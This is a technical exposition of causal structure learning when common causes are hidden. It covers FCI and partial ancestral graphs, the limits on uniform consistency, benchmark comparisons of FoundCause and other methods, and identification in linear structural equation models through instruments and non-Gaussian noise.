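The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) keeps the Markov condition and faithfulness but drops sufficiency. Its output gives separate information about each end of an edge. If there is no selection bias, the mark at Y's end of an edge between X and Y has one of three meanings:

- **Arrowhead:** Y is not a cause of X.
- **Tail:** Y is a cause of X, perhaps indirectly.
- **Circle:** the independences are compatible with either.

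The marks combine into four common kinds of edge.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y. They may also have a hidden common cause. |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other. They have a hidden common cause. |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X. Either X causes Y, or they have a hidden common cause, or both. |
| X o–o Y | X and Y are dependent whatever one conditions on. Nothing else is settled. |

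With selection bias, a tail can also mean that the variable affects which cases enter the data.

A maximal ancestral graph (MAG) has an arrowhead or a tail at each end of every edge. "Ancestral" means that it has no directed cycles, and no double-headed arrow between a variable and one of its direct or indirect causes. "Maximal" means that any two variables with no edge between them are independent given some set of the others. For the structure A → X ← U → Y with U hidden, the MAG is A → X ↔ Y.

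Like DAGs, MAGs form equivalence classes. Sadeghi and Soo (2021), in *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning*, state that two MAGs are equivalent if and only if they have edges between the same pairs of variables and the same minimal collider paths. A collider path is one on which every intermediate variable is a collider, and it is minimal if its two ends share no edge and no shorter collider path joins them through some of the same variables. FCI returns a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which summarises a class by showing an arrowhead or tail where all the members agree and a circle where they differ.

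FCI starts like PC, but with a circle at both ends of every edge. When it finds a collider, it puts arrowheads at the middle variable and leaves the circles at the far ends. It also needs extra tests, because PC's shortcut of conditioning only on neighbours can fail when causes are hidden. *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (2013) gives an example where separating two variables requires conditioning on a third that shares an edge with neither. FCI therefore uses its initial graph to find a wider set of variables to condition on, repeats the tests with subsets of these, and removes any further edges it can. It then resets all the marks to circles, orients the colliders again and applies ten more rules.

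The extra tests usually remove very few edges but often take most of the computing time. Colombo and colleagues call them infeasible when a candidate set has more than about 30 variables, since even 30 variables have over a billion subsets. Their faster variant, RFCI, skips most of these tests. It may keep an edge that FCI would remove, but its arrowheads and tails have the same causal meaning. Only two of the six general-purpose R and Python packages compared in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* offer FCI, while all six offer some version of PC.

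Given the correlations among A, X and Y, FCI returns A o→ X ←o Y. This graph has the same edges and arrowheads as PC's, with circles in place of the tails. It represents four MAGs, because each circle can be a tail or an arrowhead. They include PC's answer, A → X ← Y, and the correct one, A → X ↔ Y. The output correctly rules out an effect of X on Y but leaves open whether Y affects X.

With B included, FCI returns A o→ X ↔ Y ←o B. The collider at X puts an arrowhead at X's end of the middle edge, and the collider at Y puts one at Y's end. PC could not reconcile these two arrowheads, but FCI can, because in its output an arrowhead means only that the variable at that end does not cause the variable at the other end.

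Some methods combine score-based search with FCI's richer output. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) introduces several, along with a shortcut called LV-Dumb, which finds a DAG by score and returns the PAG of that DAG's class. In the three-variable example, LV-Dumb would correctly replace PC's tails with circles, which allow for a hidden common cause. But the class always includes the DAG itself, which has no double-headed arrows, so the PAG cannot have one either, and LV-Dumb can never show that a hidden common cause exists.

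### Revealing or excluding a hidden common cause

In the four-variable example, the double-headed arrow is positive evidence of a hidden common cause. A is related to X but not to Y, so X does not affect Y. Similarly, B is related to Y but not to X, so Y does not affect X. Yet X and Y are dependent whichever measured variables one conditions on, so some unmeasured variable must affect both, though not necessarily directly. The PAG does not show what that variable is or how strong its influence is.

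A double-headed arrow can reveal a hidden common cause only if neither variable affects the other. If X affects Y and a hidden U affects both, the MAG has a plain arrow from X to Y. As *FoundCause* (2026) points out, a correct FCI output never marks such a pair with a double-headed arrow, so a missing double-headed arrow is not evidence that two variables are unconfounded.

Some single-headed arrows do exclude a hidden common cause. If we measure Z = X + noise, an effect of X, along with A, X and Y, FCI returns A o→ X ←o Y as before, plus X → Z. The edge to Z has a tail at X because A and Z are correlated but independent given X. If X were a collider between them, conditioning on it would make them dependent.

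The same independence shows that X and Z have no hidden common cause. If a hidden variable V added to both X and Z with weight 1, conditioning on X would open the path A → X ← V → Z, and A and Z would have a correlation of about −0.22 given X instead of 0. An analyst can therefore estimate the effect of X on Z from their observed relationship, even though a hidden variable affects X and Y.

An arrow that excludes a hidden common cause in this way is called visible. *A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) gives the exact rule. The arrow X → Z is visible if some variable C has no edge to Z and meets one of two conditions. Either C has an edge to X with an arrowhead at X, or a collider path from C to X ends in an arrowhead at X and every intermediate variable on it has an arrow into Z. Here A serves as C. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) shows that if an arrow in a PAG fails this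 rule, at least one MAG in the class allows a hidden common cause.

A Y structure has two unconnected variables pointing into X and an arrow from X to Z. In *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012) developed a score-based search for Y structures that does not assume sufficiency or need to score graphs with hidden variables. The early proofs that a Y structure implies an unconfounded effect of X on Z assumed no selection bias. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves the same conclusion for an extended version of the pattern while allowing selection bias.

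Users of PC can apply a similar check. Spirtes proved that, even with hidden causes, an arrow X → Z in PC's output reflects a real effect if another arrow points into X and no third variable has edges to both X and Z. The true arrow from X to Z passes this check, while the false arrow from Y to X fails because nothing points into Y. The true arrow from A to X also fails, so failing the check is not evidence against an arrow.

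### How much stays undecided

FCI avoids false arrows by leaving many ends open, as the table shows for variations on the example. U is hidden in every row.

| True structure | FCI's output | Ends left open |
|---|---|---|
| A → X ← U → Y | A o→ X ←o Y | 2 of 4 |
| A → X ← U → Y ← B | A o→ X ↔ Y ←o B | 2 of 6 |
| A → X ← U → Y, and X → Y | Edges between all three pairs, with only circles | 6 of 6 |
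| A → X ← U → Y ← B, and X → Y | A o–o X, A o→ Y, X o→ Y, B o→ Y | 5 of 8 |
| X ← U → Y → W, and X → Y | X o–o Y o–o W | 4 of 4 |

In the third row, A and Y are dependent because A affects Y through X. Conditioning on X blocks that route but opens the path through U, so A and Y remain dependent and FCI finds no independence between them. Adding B, in the fourth row, establishes that Y does not affect X, but the edge X o→ Y would be the same if U did not exist.

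In the last row, an example of Ni's, PC returns X – Y – W. One member of that equivalence class, X → Y → W, has all the correct arrows among the measured variables. But if every weight and noise variance is 1, regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1.5, although raising X by one unit raises Y by only 1. An analyst who guessed the right directions would therefore still overestimate the effect of X on Y by 50%.

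Better orientation rules would not fill in the circles. The philosopher Jiji Zhang proved that FCI's rules are complete, which means that for every circle in a correct output, the class has at least one MAG with a tail there and one with an arrowhead. Choosing between the two marks requires information beyond the independences among these variables, such as an experiment, another measured variable, the order of events, or an assumption about the equations or the noise. In the three-variable example, randomising Y would make X and Y independent, so the circle at Y would become an arrowhead.

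## How reliable structure learning is when common causes are hidden

The guarantees for PC and FCI rely on every independence test giving the correct answer, which would take unlimited data, but real datasets may have only a few hundred cases. Mathematical results limit what any procedure can guarantee with finite data, and benchmarks give a rough idea of how well current methods do in practice.

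### Why no sample size is always enough

A procedure is consistent if its chance of a serious error, meaning one above some fixed margin, falls to zero as the number of cases grows. This can hold in a weaker or a stronger sense:

- **Pointwise consistency:** for each possible true model, the chance of a serious error goes to 0.
- **Uniform consistency:** the largest chance of a serious error under any possible model goes to 0.

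Uniform consistency means that a single sample size is large enough whichever model is true. With pointwise consistency alone, the sample size needed depends on the true model, which the analyst doesn't know.

Given suitable independence tests, PC and FCI are pointwise consistent under their assumptions. But James Robins, Richard Scheines, Peter Spirtes and Larry Wasserman proved in 2003 that no procedure is uniformly consistent under the Markov condition and faithfulness alone. Zhang and Spirtes write in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003) that this result applies when the time order of the variables is unknown, when there may be hidden common causes, or both. It does not cover the case where the analyst knows the order and has measured every common cause, since regressing each variable on the earlier ones then estimates the effects. It also excludes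 procedures that always answer "no conclusion", which never make an error but are useless.

Weak arrows cause the trouble. In the earlier example A → X → Z, a hidden common cause V of X and Z would have produced a warning sign, a correlation of −0.22 between A and Z given X. That figure assumes that A affects X with weight 1. The warning fades as the weight falls:

| Weight of A in the equation for X | Correlation of A and Z given X | Cases needed to detect it 80% of the time |
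|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 160 |
| 0.1 | −0.026 | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | −0.0026 | 1.2 million |

The error that V causes does not shrink as the weight does. The slope from regressing Z on X is 1.25 in the first row and 1.33 in the other two, although the true effect is 1 throughout. With 6,000 cases and a weight of 0.1, tests at the 5% level will usually detect that A is correlated with X and with Z, but about half the time they will miss the correlation between A and Z given X, which is the sign of confounding. The analyst would then declare the effect unconfounded and overestimate it by a third. Collecting 600,000 cases would solve the problem for that weight, but tests on that many cases would miss the confounding just as often at a weight of 0.01. Knowing that A came before X and X before Z does not help to detect it.

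A similar problem arises without hidden causes if the order of the variables is unknown. In one graph from Zhang and Spirtes's example, two variables affect X, and X affects Z. In a second graph, Z affects X, and the same two variables affect both X and Z. If their effects on X are weak, the two graphs can produce almost identical data, even though X has a substantial effect on Z in the first graph and none in the second.

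### Stronger versions of faithfulness

One reply is to assume that the troublesome models do not occur. Strong faithfulness does this by requiring every partial correlation to exceed some fixed positive number λ in size, unless the graph forces it to be zero. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, under this assumption, tests of vanishing partial correlations of the kind PC uses are uniformly consistent without modification, however small λ is. They prove this for causally sufficient variables but say that sufficiency isn't essential. Spirtes and Zhang credit Colombo and colleagues, who developed RFCI, with a uniform consistency proof under the same kind of assumption.

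The objection is that strong faithfulness is often false. Ten variables have 11,520 combinations of a pair and a conditioning set, and near-cancellation in any one of them violates the assumption. Caroline Uhler and colleagues analysed the problem in 2013, and Spirtes and Zhang take their results to indicate that strong faithfulness is likely to fail, especially with many variables. A tiny λ would make the assumption more likely to hold but the guarantee less useful. With 1,000 cases, a test at the 5% level reliably detects only partial correlations above about 0.09, so the guarantee has little practical value if λ is much smaller than that.

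Spirtes and Zhang propose a weaker assumption, k-triangle-faithfulness, which allows weak arrows. It applies only to triangles, meaning three variables with an arrow between each pair. In a triangle, the direct effect of X on Z can cancel against the path through the third variable, Y. The assumption limits this cancellation, so a strong arrow between X and Z cannot leave only a tiny correlation between them. The partial correlation between X and Z must be at least k times the weight of their arrow, for every conditioning set that leaves out Y if Y is a non-collider, or that includes Y if Y is a collider.

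Under this assumption, Spirtes and Zhang obtain a uniformly consistent estimator of both the equivalence class and the effects that the class identifies. Their result covers only linear models with normally distributed noise and no hidden common causes, so it doesn't help with the example of V. They also say it isn't clear whether their assumption is substantially more likely to hold in practice, or whether their modified procedures are substantially more accurate.

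If the Markov condition holds, an analyst can test part of the faithfulness assumption by checking whether any DAG implies exactly the independences in the data. The earlier example with two colliders that need opposite arrows would fail this check, but the three-variable example would pass.

The 2003 theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often such cases arise. Spirtes and Zhang mention biological studies in which experiments confirmed some of the effects these procedures had inferred. Tests on data with a known or supposedly known graph can estimate how often the procedures go wrong.

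### FoundCause and the 14 benchmarks

Most benchmarks score a method by its F1 for arrows, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the method's arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows that it finds). F1 is 1 for a perfect graph and low if either share is low.

*FoundCause* reports one of the broadest recent comparisons and introduces a neural network of the same name with about 139 million parameters. Researchers at Amazon Web Services trained the network only on synthetic structural causal models. Training ran for 300 rounds, each with about 15,200 datasets, most of them newly generated. Each dataset had 2 to 50 recorded variables and 100 to 599 cases, and the number of hidden variables was up to 30% of the number recorded. For each pair of variables, the network receives the raw data and 45 statistics, such as correlations and measures of asymmetry. It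 outputs the probability of an arrow in each direction and, separately, the probability of a hidden common cause.

FoundCause had the highest average F1, 0.531, in a comparison with 11 classical methods and 7 pretrained ones on 14 benchmarks. It narrowly beat GRaSP, a classical method that searches over orderings of the variables, which scored 0.516. GES scored 0.51, FCI 0.46 and PC 0.45. FoundCause and GRaSP were each best on only 3 of the 14 benchmarks.

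Eight of the 14 datasets are simulations, and FoundCause's lead comes entirely from them. On the simulated datasets, the published scores average 0.67 for FoundCause and 0.62 for GRaSP. On the six measured datasets, FoundCause averages 0.34, behind GRaSP (0.38), GES (0.39) and even FCI (0.35). Two other pretrained models, CDFM (0.40) and a later version of TabCausal (0.43), did better on the measured data. Six datasets are too few for a firm ranking, particularly since they come from only three systems: signalling proteins in cells, an optical apparatus and one web shop.

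The scoring also favours methods that give every edge a definite direction. It counts an undirected edge as an arrow in each direction, so when PC correctly leaves an edge undirected because the data cannot determine its direction, it gets one correct arrow and one false one. It counts FCI's edge X o→ Y as an arrow from X to Y, even though the edge allows for a hidden common cause instead. These rules make it possible to compare different kinds of output, but FCI loses points for marking what is uncertain, even though this protects its users from false arrows.

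### Finding the pairs with a hidden common cause

*FoundCause* also directly tests whether methods can detect hidden common causes. The researchers removed a random 15% of the variables from each dataset, usually in ten different ways, and checked whether each method could identify the remaining pairs that shared a removed cause. FoundCause flags a pair if it gives a hidden common cause a probability above 0.5. FCI flags pairs with a double-headed arrow, and CDFM flags pairs with arrows in both directions.

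Only 698 of the 37,074 pairs were confounded. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets. Its last row, calculated from the published counts, shows what a rule that flags every pair would score.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.058 | 0.338 | 0.087 |
| FCI | 0.065 | 0.127 | 0.064 |
| CDFM | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.052 |
| Flag every pair | 0.054 | 1 | 0.097 |

None of the methods beat the rule that flags every pair. At FoundCause's precision, an analyst would need to investigate about 17 flagged pairs to find one that was confounded. FoundCause's lead over FCI and CDFM depends on two datasets. Without them, its F1 is 0.031, compared with 0.057 for FCI and 0.056 for CDFM.

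Two features of the test make the methods look worse than they are. First, it counts pairs in which one variable affects the other, which a correct FCI output never marks with a double-headed arrow. Without such pairs, FoundCause scores 0.158, CDFM 0.077 and FCI 0.075. Second, F1 depends on each method's threshold for flagging a pair. Average precision instead measures how well a method ranks pairs from most to least likely to have a hidden common cause. CDFM gets 0.128 and FoundCause 0.115, compared with about 0.05 for a random ranking.

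A result in an appendix casts doubt on what that information is. The researchers reran FoundCause and FCI on the complete datasets, which include the common cause of each of these pairs. A method that detects *hidden* common causes should stop flagging a pair once its common cause is in the data. FoundCause flagged 19.0% of pairs in the complete data and 19.2% with the variables removed. Among the listed pairs, it flagged 32% and 34%. FCI flagged 5.0% of pairs in the complete data and 5.4% with the variables removed. A flag from either method therefore indicates at most that two variables have a common cause, which may already be in the dataset. In theory FCI should do better, because conditioning on a recorded common cause removes the dependence it creates. Its failure to do so suggests that its independence tests were often wrong on these data.

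The part of the network that predicts hidden common causes also did not improve its arrows. When the researchers removed it and retrained the network, the average F1 for arrows rose from 0.531 to 0.571, although a measure of how well the network ranks possible arrows fell slightly. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, the experiment gives no sign that allowing for hidden common causes helps the network draw fewer false arrows.

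### Rankings on synthetic and real data

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, tested whether the methods that do best on synthetic benchmarks also do best on real data. They compared 18 methods, including their own, TabCausal. They built 1,000 synthetic models, 100 models of everyday processes such as a household's exposure to wildfire smoke, and 100 models based on scientific formulas. They also used 13 real datasets with published graphs. The table shows average F1 from observational data for three pretrained models.

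| Method | Synthetic | Everyday processes | Formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Of the three methods, FoundCause does best on all three families of constructed models and worst on real data, where CDFM was the best of all the methods tested. FoundCause's own benchmarks show a similar split between simulated and measured datasets, but the two studies are not fully independent because both use the protein, web-shop and optical data. The real-data averages also come from only 13 datasets, and scores vary widely between them. Two of the 13 are web-shop tables that, according to *FoundCause*, contain the same measurements with the columns in a different order.

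More data would not have brought the methods' scores up to that of a perfect graph. In a test on synthetic models with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 cases to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Two other pretrained models got worse between 1,000 and 10,000 cases.

CausalArena mostly measures how well methods recover arrows among recorded variables, so it provides little evidence about hidden common causes. Its closest test is a group of synthetic models in which variables without recorded causes share a common factor. Two search methods, CDIS and GIES (a relative of GES), did worse on these models than their general performance would predict. Li and colleagues suggest that the methods may have wrongly inferred arrows from the shared variation, which would be the same error PC made with a hidden common cause.

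### How synthetic benchmarks can flatter a method

In some synthetic data, the variables' variances reveal the causal order. In a chain X → M → Y where every weight and noise variance is 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order, but in real data the variances depend on the choice of units. Rescaling every variable to variance 1 removes this information. FoundCause rescales its raw inputs this way, but one of its 45 statistics still contains the ratio of the two variables' original spreads.

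Sorting variables by variance can mislead when a common cause is hidden. In the earlier example, where A affects X and a hidden U affects both X and Y, the variances of A, Y and X are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting would place Y before X and so favour the false arrow from Y to X.

Programs that generate benchmark data often produce only certain kinds of hidden common cause. Sun, Markham and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing pitfalls in implicit unobserved confounding synthesis*, examine the common practice of leaving out the hidden variable and correlating the noise terms of the recorded variables instead. Because not every set of correlations is mathematically possible, many generators ensure a valid set by making each noise term's variance 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of its covariances with the others. If the noise terms of five variables all have the same positive covariance c with one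 another, each has variance 1 + 4c, and their correlation, c/(1 + 4c), is always below 0.25. A single hidden cause that strongly affects all five variables could produce correlations of 0.5, but these generators never produce such a case.

Many of the same generators add a hidden common cause only to pairs in which neither variable affects the other. This excludes the case that matters most for estimating an effect, where X affects Y and a hidden cause affects both. Sun and colleagues also criticise generators that give hidden variables no causes of their own. In the job-training example, motivation could be a hidden common cause that itself depends on a recorded variable such as past income. They recommend generating a complete DAG and then hiding some of its variables. FoundCause's generator does roughly this, but it usually labels a pair as unconfounded if the correlation between the two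 variables is below 0.1, so the network gets little training on weak or nearly cancelled confounding.

Pretrained models raise a further problem because the test data may resemble their training data. FoundCause's F1 for confounded pairs was 0.299 on 40 new datasets from its own training generator, more than three times its score on the benchmarks. Li and colleagues looked for this effect in CausalArena by comparing types of model that each method's developers say they trained on with types they don't mention. FoundCause scored about 60% above a group of four classical methods on both, so its lead on synthetic data does not come only from familiar types. But both sets of types came from the same synthetic collection, so this comparison can't explain the fall on real data. Any public benchmark can also end up in a later model's training data, so Li and colleagues have so far released only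 half of their constructed models.

Scoring estimated effects instead of arrows avoids some of these problems, but the ranking of methods can still depend on the generator. Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025), in *CausalProfiler*, built a generator that lets users choose the type of equation, the number of variables and the share of variables to hide. They compared four neural methods for estimating the average effect of an intervention. DCM had the lowest mean squared error when the equations were linear (0.15, against 0.42 to 0.46 for the others) and the highest when they were small neural networks (0.028, against 0.009 to 0.016).

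Hidden common causes make such scores harder to interpret. Panayiotou and colleagues point out that if the data and assumptions do not identify an effect, the error partly reflects the method's default assumptions. Suppose every pair of variables in a benchmark has a correlation of 0.5. A method that always assumes X causes Y estimates an effect of 0.5 for each pair. If X causes Y in 90% of the pairs and a hidden variable explains the correlation in the rest, the method's mean squared error is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. If the split is half and half, the same method's error is 0.125, which is five times higher.

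### Published graphs as the answer key

Real data avoid the faults of a data generator, but scoring a method on them still requires a correct graph. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the published graphs for their real datasets rest on expert judgement or experimental evidence, and that nobody has independently verified them as the true DAGs. A method can therefore be penalised for finding a real effect that the experts missed.

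A published DAG usually can't represent hidden common causes. In the web-shop data, each variable is the average delay of one service, and the DAG used as the answer key has an arrow from each service to the services that call it. A surge of customers probably slows many services at once, but the number of customers isn't among the variables. A method that correctly reported a hidden common cause of two delays would get no credit for it in the main benchmark, and would lose points if the scoring converted its answer into a pair of arrows.

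Scores on such a benchmark are better evidence of how methods rank on similar data than of whether a given arrow is causal in a new dataset, and even the ranking changed between synthetic and real datasets. An F1 of 0.5, for example, doesn't mean that each arrow in a new dataset has a 50% chance of being causal. The low scores for confounded pairs are more informative because the researchers removed the variables themselves, so in the simulated datasets they knew exactly which pairs shared a removed cause. The methods did badly on these pairs in most of those datasets.

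The light tunnel, an optical apparatus, is the most convincing of the real tests because its builders know which components affect which sensors. When 15% of the tunnel's variables were removed, FoundCause's F1 for confounded pairs was 0.42, against 0.15 for FCI and 0.13 for flagging every pair as confounded. CDFM ranked the pairs better than FoundCause did, but scored 0 because of where it set its threshold. So methods can sometimes detect hidden common causes in physical measurements. But this is only one apparatus, and the experimenters drew its settings at random, which rules out many of the hidden common causes that analysts worry about in surveys or medical records.

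## Linear structural equation models and what their covariances cannot tell

In a linear structural equation model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. Benchmarks can only estimate how often hidden common causes mislead an algorithm, but in a linear model we can calculate the exact size of the resulting error and work out which further assumptions would be enough to remove it.

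### From equations to covariances

Let **X** be a column of measured variables. The model is

**X** = B**X** + e

Row i of the matrix B holds the direct effects of the other variables on variable i, and e holds one noise term per variable. Let Ω be the covariance matrix of the noise terms. Three steps lead from B and Ω to Σ, the covariance matrix of the data:

1. Collect the variables on one side: (I − B)**X** = e, where I is the identity matrix.
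2. Solve for the variables: **X** = (I − B)⁻¹e. The inverse always exists if the graph has no cycles.
3. Take covariances: Σ = (I − B)⁻¹ Ω (I − B)⁻ᵀ, where the superscript −ᵀ means the inverse, transposed.

Each entry of (I − B)⁻¹ is the total effect of one variable on another, summed over all directed paths. In the trek rule, the graphical form of the same result, the covariance of two variables is a sum with one term for every path between them that contains no collider. The rule goes back to Sewall Wright, and *Half-trek criterion for generic identifiability of linear structural equation models* (2011) restates it.

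Under causal sufficiency the noise terms are independent, so Ω is diagonal. Suppose hidden variables U affect the measured ones with weights C, so that **X** = B**X** + CU + noise. An analyst who leaves out U can still write **X** = B**X** + e, but e is then CU + noise. If the hidden variables are independent with variance 1, then Ω = CCᵀ + D, where D is the diagonal matrix of the remaining noise variances. A hidden common cause therefore makes the errors correlated. For example, if U affects X with weight 1.25 and Y with weight 2.4, the errors of X and Y have covariance 1.25 × 2.4 = 3.

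In *Trek-Based Parameter Identification for Linear Causal Models With Arbitrarily Structured Latent Variables*, Sturma and Drton (2025) derive a more general version in which measured variables can also affect hidden ones. In their example, traffic density affects air pollution, which nobody measures directly, and air pollution affects the carbon monoxide reading. B then includes the effect of traffic on carbon monoxide through pollution, and only the rest of the hidden variables' influence goes into Ω.

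For two variables, where X affects Y with weight β, the matrix formula reduces to three equations:

- Var(X) = ω₁
- Cov(X, Y) = βω₁ + ω₁₂
- Var(Y) = β²ω₁ + 2βω₁₂ + ω₂

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the error variances and ω₁₂ is the error covariance. The data give the three left-hand sides, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns. Assuming causal sufficiency sets ω₁₂ to zero, which leaves three unknowns and a single solution.

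### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose the true equation is Y = βX + γU + noise, and the noise is independent of both X and U. Taking the covariance of each side with X gives Cov(X, Y) = β Var(X) + γ Cov(U, X). An analyst who regresses Y on X alone gets the slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), which is therefore

slope = β + γ × Cov(U, X)/Var(X)

The last term, the omitted-variable bias, is the effect of U on Y multiplied by how much the expected value of U rises per unit of X. The bias is zero if U does not affect Y or is uncorrelated with X. In the job-training example, leaving out motivation makes the programme look more effective than it is.

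The formula also works when the regression includes measured controls. Strezhnev (2026) explains in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* that one first subtracts from X, Y and U whatever the controls predict, then applies the formula to what is left. The formula doesn't include the number of cases, so collecting more of them doesn't change the bias.

### One covariance matrix, three effects

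Suppose Var(X) = 2, Var(Y) = 6 and Cov(X, Y) = 3. Regressing Y on X then gives a slope of 3/2 = 1.5. Each model in the table reproduces both variances and the covariance, with a hidden variable U of variance 1.

| Model | Equations | Noise variances of X and Y | Effect of X on Y | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding | X = noise; Y = 1.5X + noise | 2 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Partial confounding | X = U + noise; Y = X + U + noise | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
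| Pure confounding | X = 1.25U + noise; Y = 2.4U + noise | 0.44 and 0.24 | 0 | 1.5 |

With partial confounding, Cov(U, X) is 1, so the bias is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. With pure confounding, the bias is 2.4 × 1.25/2 = 1.5, which accounts for the whole slope. The expected Y after observing X = 2 is 3 in every model, just as the forecasts were also the same in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5. But if somebody sets X to 2, the expected Y is 3, 2 or 0, depending on the model.

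More data of the same kind make the analyst more confident without making the answer more accurate. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is about 1.33 to 1.67. With a million cases it is 1.498 to 1.502, even if the true effect is 0.

We can satisfy the three equations for any effect β, not just those in the three models, by choosing ω₁₂ = 3 − 2β and ω₂ = 6 − 6β + 2β². Errors with this covariance and variance are possible as long as their correlation is between −1 and 1, which requires (3 − 2β)² < 2(6 − 6β + 2β²). This simplifies to 9 < 12, which holds for every β. Even an effect of −10 fits the data, although the errors would then need a correlation of 0.997. The covariances alone therefore cannot rule out any value of β, and any method that picks one must add an assumption.

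### Instruments

An instrument is a measured variable Z that affects X, shares no hidden common cause with Y, and affects Y only through X. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a learning algorithm may produce a model in which higher prices increase sales. Fuel cost is an instrument if it changes ticket prices but has no other connection with sales.

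To see how this helps, take the covariance of Z with both sides of Y = βX + e. This gives Cov(Z, Y) = β Cov(Z, X) + Cov(Z, e). The assumptions make the last term zero, so

β = Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X)

In the example, suppose Z has variance 1 and contributes to X's noise with a weight of 0.5. Then Cov(Z, X) is 0.5 in all three models, while Cov(Z, Y) is 0.75 with no confounding, 0.5 with partial confounding and 0 with pure confounding. The ratio Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X) is therefore 1.5, 1 or 0, which is the correct effect in each model.

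If Z also affects Y directly, the ratio is wrong by Cov(Z, e)/Cov(Z, X). A direct effect of 0.1 produces an error of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If Z affected X with a weight of only 0.05, the same direct effect would produce an error of 2, four times the bias of the ordinary regression under partial confounding. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) proves more generally that a weak instrument magnifies even slight violations of its assumptions. *The Multiplicative Quasi-Instrumental Variable Model* (2026) simulated a direct effect and found that four estimators that ignored it had biases of about 2 to 3.3 at every sample size, while their standard errors shrank with larger samples. For airline tickets, a direct effect is easy to imagine, because expensive fuel also makes driving more expensive and may persuade some people to fly.

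An analyst can check from the data that Z is related to X, but with one instrument no test can show that Z is unrelated to e. In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) replicated 70 instrument designs from 67 articles in three leading journals and found signs that this assumption often fails. Researchers usually use instruments because they fear that ordinary regression overestimates an effect. Yet the instrument estimate was larger in magnitude than the regression estimate in 68 of the 70 designs, and at least five times larger in 24.

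Lal and colleagues also found that the gap was widest where the instrument was weakest, but only in studies with non-experimental instruments. A small direct effect divided by a small covariance would produce this pattern. They acknowledge that measurement error and differences in effects between people could contribute, so the result doesn't show which individual estimates are wrong. But it suggests that an analyst with a weak, non-experimental instrument may do better to report the ordinary regression and its likely bias.

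An instrument is one case of a more general approach, in which an analyst who already knows the graph works out whether the covariances determine an effect. The half-trek criterion of 2011 is a condition on the graph that guarantees that they do. *Half-Trek Criterion for Identifiability of Latent Variable Models* (2022) extends it to hidden variables that affect many or all of the measured ones, and Sturma and Drton extend it to hidden variables that affect one another. In their example, the total effect of traffic on carbon monoxide is the regression slope, because nothing in their graph affects traffic. These criteria assume that the graph is correct. If the graph omits a cause of traffic that also affects the carbon monoxide reading, such as the weather, the same formula gives a biased estimate with no sign of the error.

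### Non-Gaussian noise

Means and covariances fully describe a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so normally distributed data contain no other information. Other distributions contain more. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model that Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses this extra information to find the whole causal graph. It assumes that the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, and that there are no hidden common causes.

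Since **X** = (I − B)⁻¹e, the measured variables are mixtures of independent noise terms. Independent component analysis can separate such mixtures, much as it can separate voices recorded by several microphones, but it recovers the noise terms only in an unknown order and on unknown scales. Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, explain how the absence of cycles resolves both problems. Only one ordering of the rows of the estimated I − B has no zeros on the diagonal, and dividing each row by its diagonal entry then gives the correct scale.

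With two variables, a simpler test is to regress Y on X and check whether the residual is independent of X, not merely uncorrelated with it. If X causes Y without confounding, the residual is Y's own noise, which is independent of X. With partial confounding, the residual Y − 1.5X equals 0.5U − 0.5 × (X's noise) + Y's noise. This is uncorrelated with X, but U and X's noise also contribute to X, so the residual is independent of X only if both are normal. Otherwise, regressing X on Y fails the test too. Non-Gaussian data can therefore rule out both unconfounded models, although a LiNGAM program that only outputs graphs without hidden causes will still output one of them.

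Versions of LiNGAM with latent (hidden) variables try to recover the effect anyway. Under partial confounding, we can substitute the equation for X into the equation for Y:

- X = U + X's noise
- Y = 2U + X's noise + Y's noise

Enough non-Gaussian data would reveal that X contains two independent ingredients and that Y contains twice as much of one as of the other. But the data wouldn't show which ingredient is the hidden cause and which is X's own noise. If we exchange them, the effect of X on Y becomes 2 and the hidden variable affects Y with weight −1. Non-Gaussianity thus narrows the possible effects of X on Y from any number to either 1 or 2. *Learning Sparsest Linear Causal DAGs with Latent Confounders via Higher-Order Cumulants* (Cai and Hara, 2026) describes this exchange, which researchers call a swap.

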